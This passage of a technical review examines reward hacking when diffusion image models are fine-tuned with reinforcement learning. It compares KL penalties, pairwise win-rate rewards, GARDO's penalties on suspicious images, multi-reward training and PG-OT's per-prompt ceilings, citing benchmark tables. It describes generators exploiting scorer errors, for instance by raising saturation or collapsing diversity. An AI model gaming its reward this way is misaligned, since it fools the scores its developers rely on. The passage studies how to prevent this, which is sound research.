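The simplest remedy is to skip the division. He et al. tried this while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with no KL penalty, to render text. After 600 steps, text accuracy was 0.92 without the division and 0.93 with it. HPSv3 fell from the base model's 9.70 to 8.32 without the division and to 8.11 with it, so the division explains only a small part of the damage in this test. It may matter more for learned preference scores than for a rule that counts wrong letters.

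### Comparing images in pairs

*Pref-GRPO* instead rewards each image's win rate within its group, with a vision-language model judging every pair.

If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* attributes part of its stability to this wider spread. But it then divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which gives the same four advantages as the evenly spaced scores above, from −1.34 to 1.34. Four almost identical images therefore still produce a full-strength update.

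With win rates, the margin of victory no longer matters. If four images score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90, the top image has an advantage of 1.73 using the scores and 1.34 using win rates. The win-rate advantage stays at 1.34 however far ahead the image is, so an image whose score is far too high gains no more than a narrow winner. A judge model that compares two images together may also rank them more accurately.

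Another experiment separates the effect of win rates from that of the judge. Converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates appeared to remove much of the drift towards dark images in the samples, but raised the score on UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, only from 63.6 to 64.3. Using the pairwise judge raised it to 69.5, so most of the measured improvement came from the judge.

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size, so Flow-GRPO's usual group of 24 would need 276 comparisons per prompt. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 images it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Randomly reversing a tenth of the judge's choices did limited harm, lowering the UniGenBench score to 67.9. A consistent bias is more dangerous because if the judge always prefers the more saturated image, the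 most saturated image in the group wins every comparison.

### Does a KL penalty do more than slow training?

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) sets the strength of the KL penalty so that the divergence stays small and nearly constant during training. The paper argues that this isn't equivalent to stopping early, because the model trained on GenEval with the penalty matched the score of the one trained without it and had much better image quality.

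In May 2026, Liang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the penalty mainly slows training and that penalised and unpenalised models show similar hacking once their rewards are comparable. They give no scores or images for this comparison.

The Flow-GRPO result is also inconclusive. Both models scored 0.95, close to the maximum, so the unpenalised one could have reached that level early and then kept deteriorating while its score barely changed. An earlier checkpoint might have looked much better.

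The results that He and colleagues report for DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium come closer to a fair test. Diversity here is the average distance between the features of images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Training on GenEval | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.8 |
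| No KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 4.23 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 4.87 | 13.9 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 4.55 | 13.7 |

At 1,200 steps the penalised model had nearly matched the unpenalised model on GenEval and scored far higher on HPSv3, which supports Liu and colleagues. But the penalised model's HPSv3 and aesthetic scores fell as its GenEval score rose, and most of its loss of diversity had happened by step 400, so the penalty hadn't prevented damage. The unpenalised model's GenEval score was also still slightly higher, and much of the damage to that model may have happened while it gained the last few points.

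To settle whether the penalty only slows training or also leads it to better solutions, researchers could train one base model with several penalty strengths, including zero, and several random seeds, saving checkpoints often. Blinded raters would compare checkpoints with equal rewards, for example at GenEval scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, judging both single images and sets of images for the same prompt. Penalised models would look better at the same reward if the penalty led to better solutions, but no different if it only slowed training.

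Each run should also continue well past the comparison point. Two models may look equally good when they first reach the target, but one that keeps its quality for another thousand steps is easier to train safely than one whose training must stop at exactly the right moment. The experiment should also record the KL divergence from the base model. If a penalised model stayed closer to the base model and still produced hacked images, distance would be the wrong thing to limit, as the DDRL paper concluded for video.

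### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

Applying a KL penalty to every image also limits useful changes. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked them to draw ten. The model trained without the penalty was correct 28% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained with a KL weight of 0.04.

GARDO therefore penalises only images whose training reward seems too high. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy (the training reward), but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, or 0.70. At first, the KL penalty applies to the tenth of the images with the highest suspicion scores, and GARDO adjusts that share during training.

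GARDO also resets the reference model to the current model after at most 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. This keeps the penalty from stalling training, but leaves the total distance from the base model unlimited.

To encourage diversity, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on features from an image-recognition network. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward for distinctive images, but it usually reduces the advantage, because the average distance between two of the base model's images is only about 0.2. A good image at a distance of 0.2 keeps a fifth of its advantage, and a near-duplicate at 0.02 keeps a fiftieth. Bad images keep their full negative advantage, so the model can't gain by producing images that are distinctive but bad.

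The table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval with a group-relative method.

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.4 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.9 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
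| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.3 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The model trained with GARDO learned as fast as the one trained without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though its HPSv3 and PickScore scores ended slightly below the base model's. On the counting test, it drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, more often than the unpenalised model.

The diversity term was less effective with DiffusionNFT, where diversity still fell from 21.8 to 14.6. GARDO can't detect an exploit that fools all three scorers. The evidence for GARDO consists of automatic scores and sample images. He et al. note that running additional scorers may be too demanding for video.

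### Training on several rewards

GARDO uses its extra scorers only to decide which images to penalise. The more common approach is to train on several rewards at once, so that a shortcut has to score well on all of them. When Liang and colleagues added HPSv2.1 to GenEval, the model kept the requested objects, and the backgrounds became richer. Hacking started later and was less severe, but it still appeared with enough training, so they also recommend stopping early.

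Spreading training over several goals also slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues' method scored 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPSv2.1 when trained on each separately. Training on both at once, along with CLIP, which measures prompt agreement, gave 0.924 and 0.313. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward learned to render text much more slowly than one trained with GARDO.

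Averaging several scorers can cancel errors only if the errors differ. The average of four scorers with independent errors of equal size has half the typical error of one, but if all four overrate saturated colour, the average will too. Adding a reward for a missing quality therefore works well when the original reward omits that quality, but less well when the generator exploits scoring errors. It doesn't address diversity collapse unless one of the rewards measures variety.

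### A ceiling for each prompt

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking arises because the highest reward a good image can reach varies by prompt. A method that sets the same target for every prompt pushes some images past that maximum, where only shortcuts can raise the score.

The loss they criticise is a constant minus the total reward. Giving each prompt its own constant would change nothing, because the gradient doesn't depend on the constant. The useful part of their idea is to stop optimising the reward once an image is good enough for its prompt.

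Their method, PG-OT, works in three stages:

1. Before training, the base model generates 50 images per prompt, and four reward models score them. The program keeps the images that no other image beats, meaning that none is at least as good on every reward and better on one. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those of the images it kept, using a DRaFT-style gradient. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance, decides which target each image moves towards.
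2. A vision-language model looks for early signs of hacking. When it finds them, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
3. Training continues on the two remaining rewards, ICT and HP, with targets taken from the current model's own images, so the ceilings can rise.

In the first stage, an image with no target above it gets no further push. The third stage loosens this limit and depends on the remaining rewards being reliable. ICT and HP agreed with human choices about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. However, ICT and one of the two datasets behind these figures came from earlier work by the same group.

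Ba and colleagues measure how often a trained model's image beats the base model's on all four rewards at once, which an average score can hide. When they applied PG-OT to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 17.1% of images were better on all four, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Only 2.4% of the PG-OT images were worse on all four. If the rewards were unrelated and training had no effect, about 6% of images would be better on all four and about 6% would be worse.

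Fixed ceilings alone achieved little by this measure, with 7.4% of images better on every reward and 7.2% worse. Adding the second stage, which removes unreliable rewards, raised the share of better images to 14.9%. Human votes also suggest that the choice of reward matters a lot. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT to the base model in 76% of comparisons, but preferred it to a model trained on HP alone in only 61%.

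Preparing the ceilings adds little computation. It took about two hours, or 12% of the training time. But the ceilings are limited by what the base model can generate. If all 50 images for a prompt show the cat on the wrong side of the dog, the first stage has no correct example to aim for.
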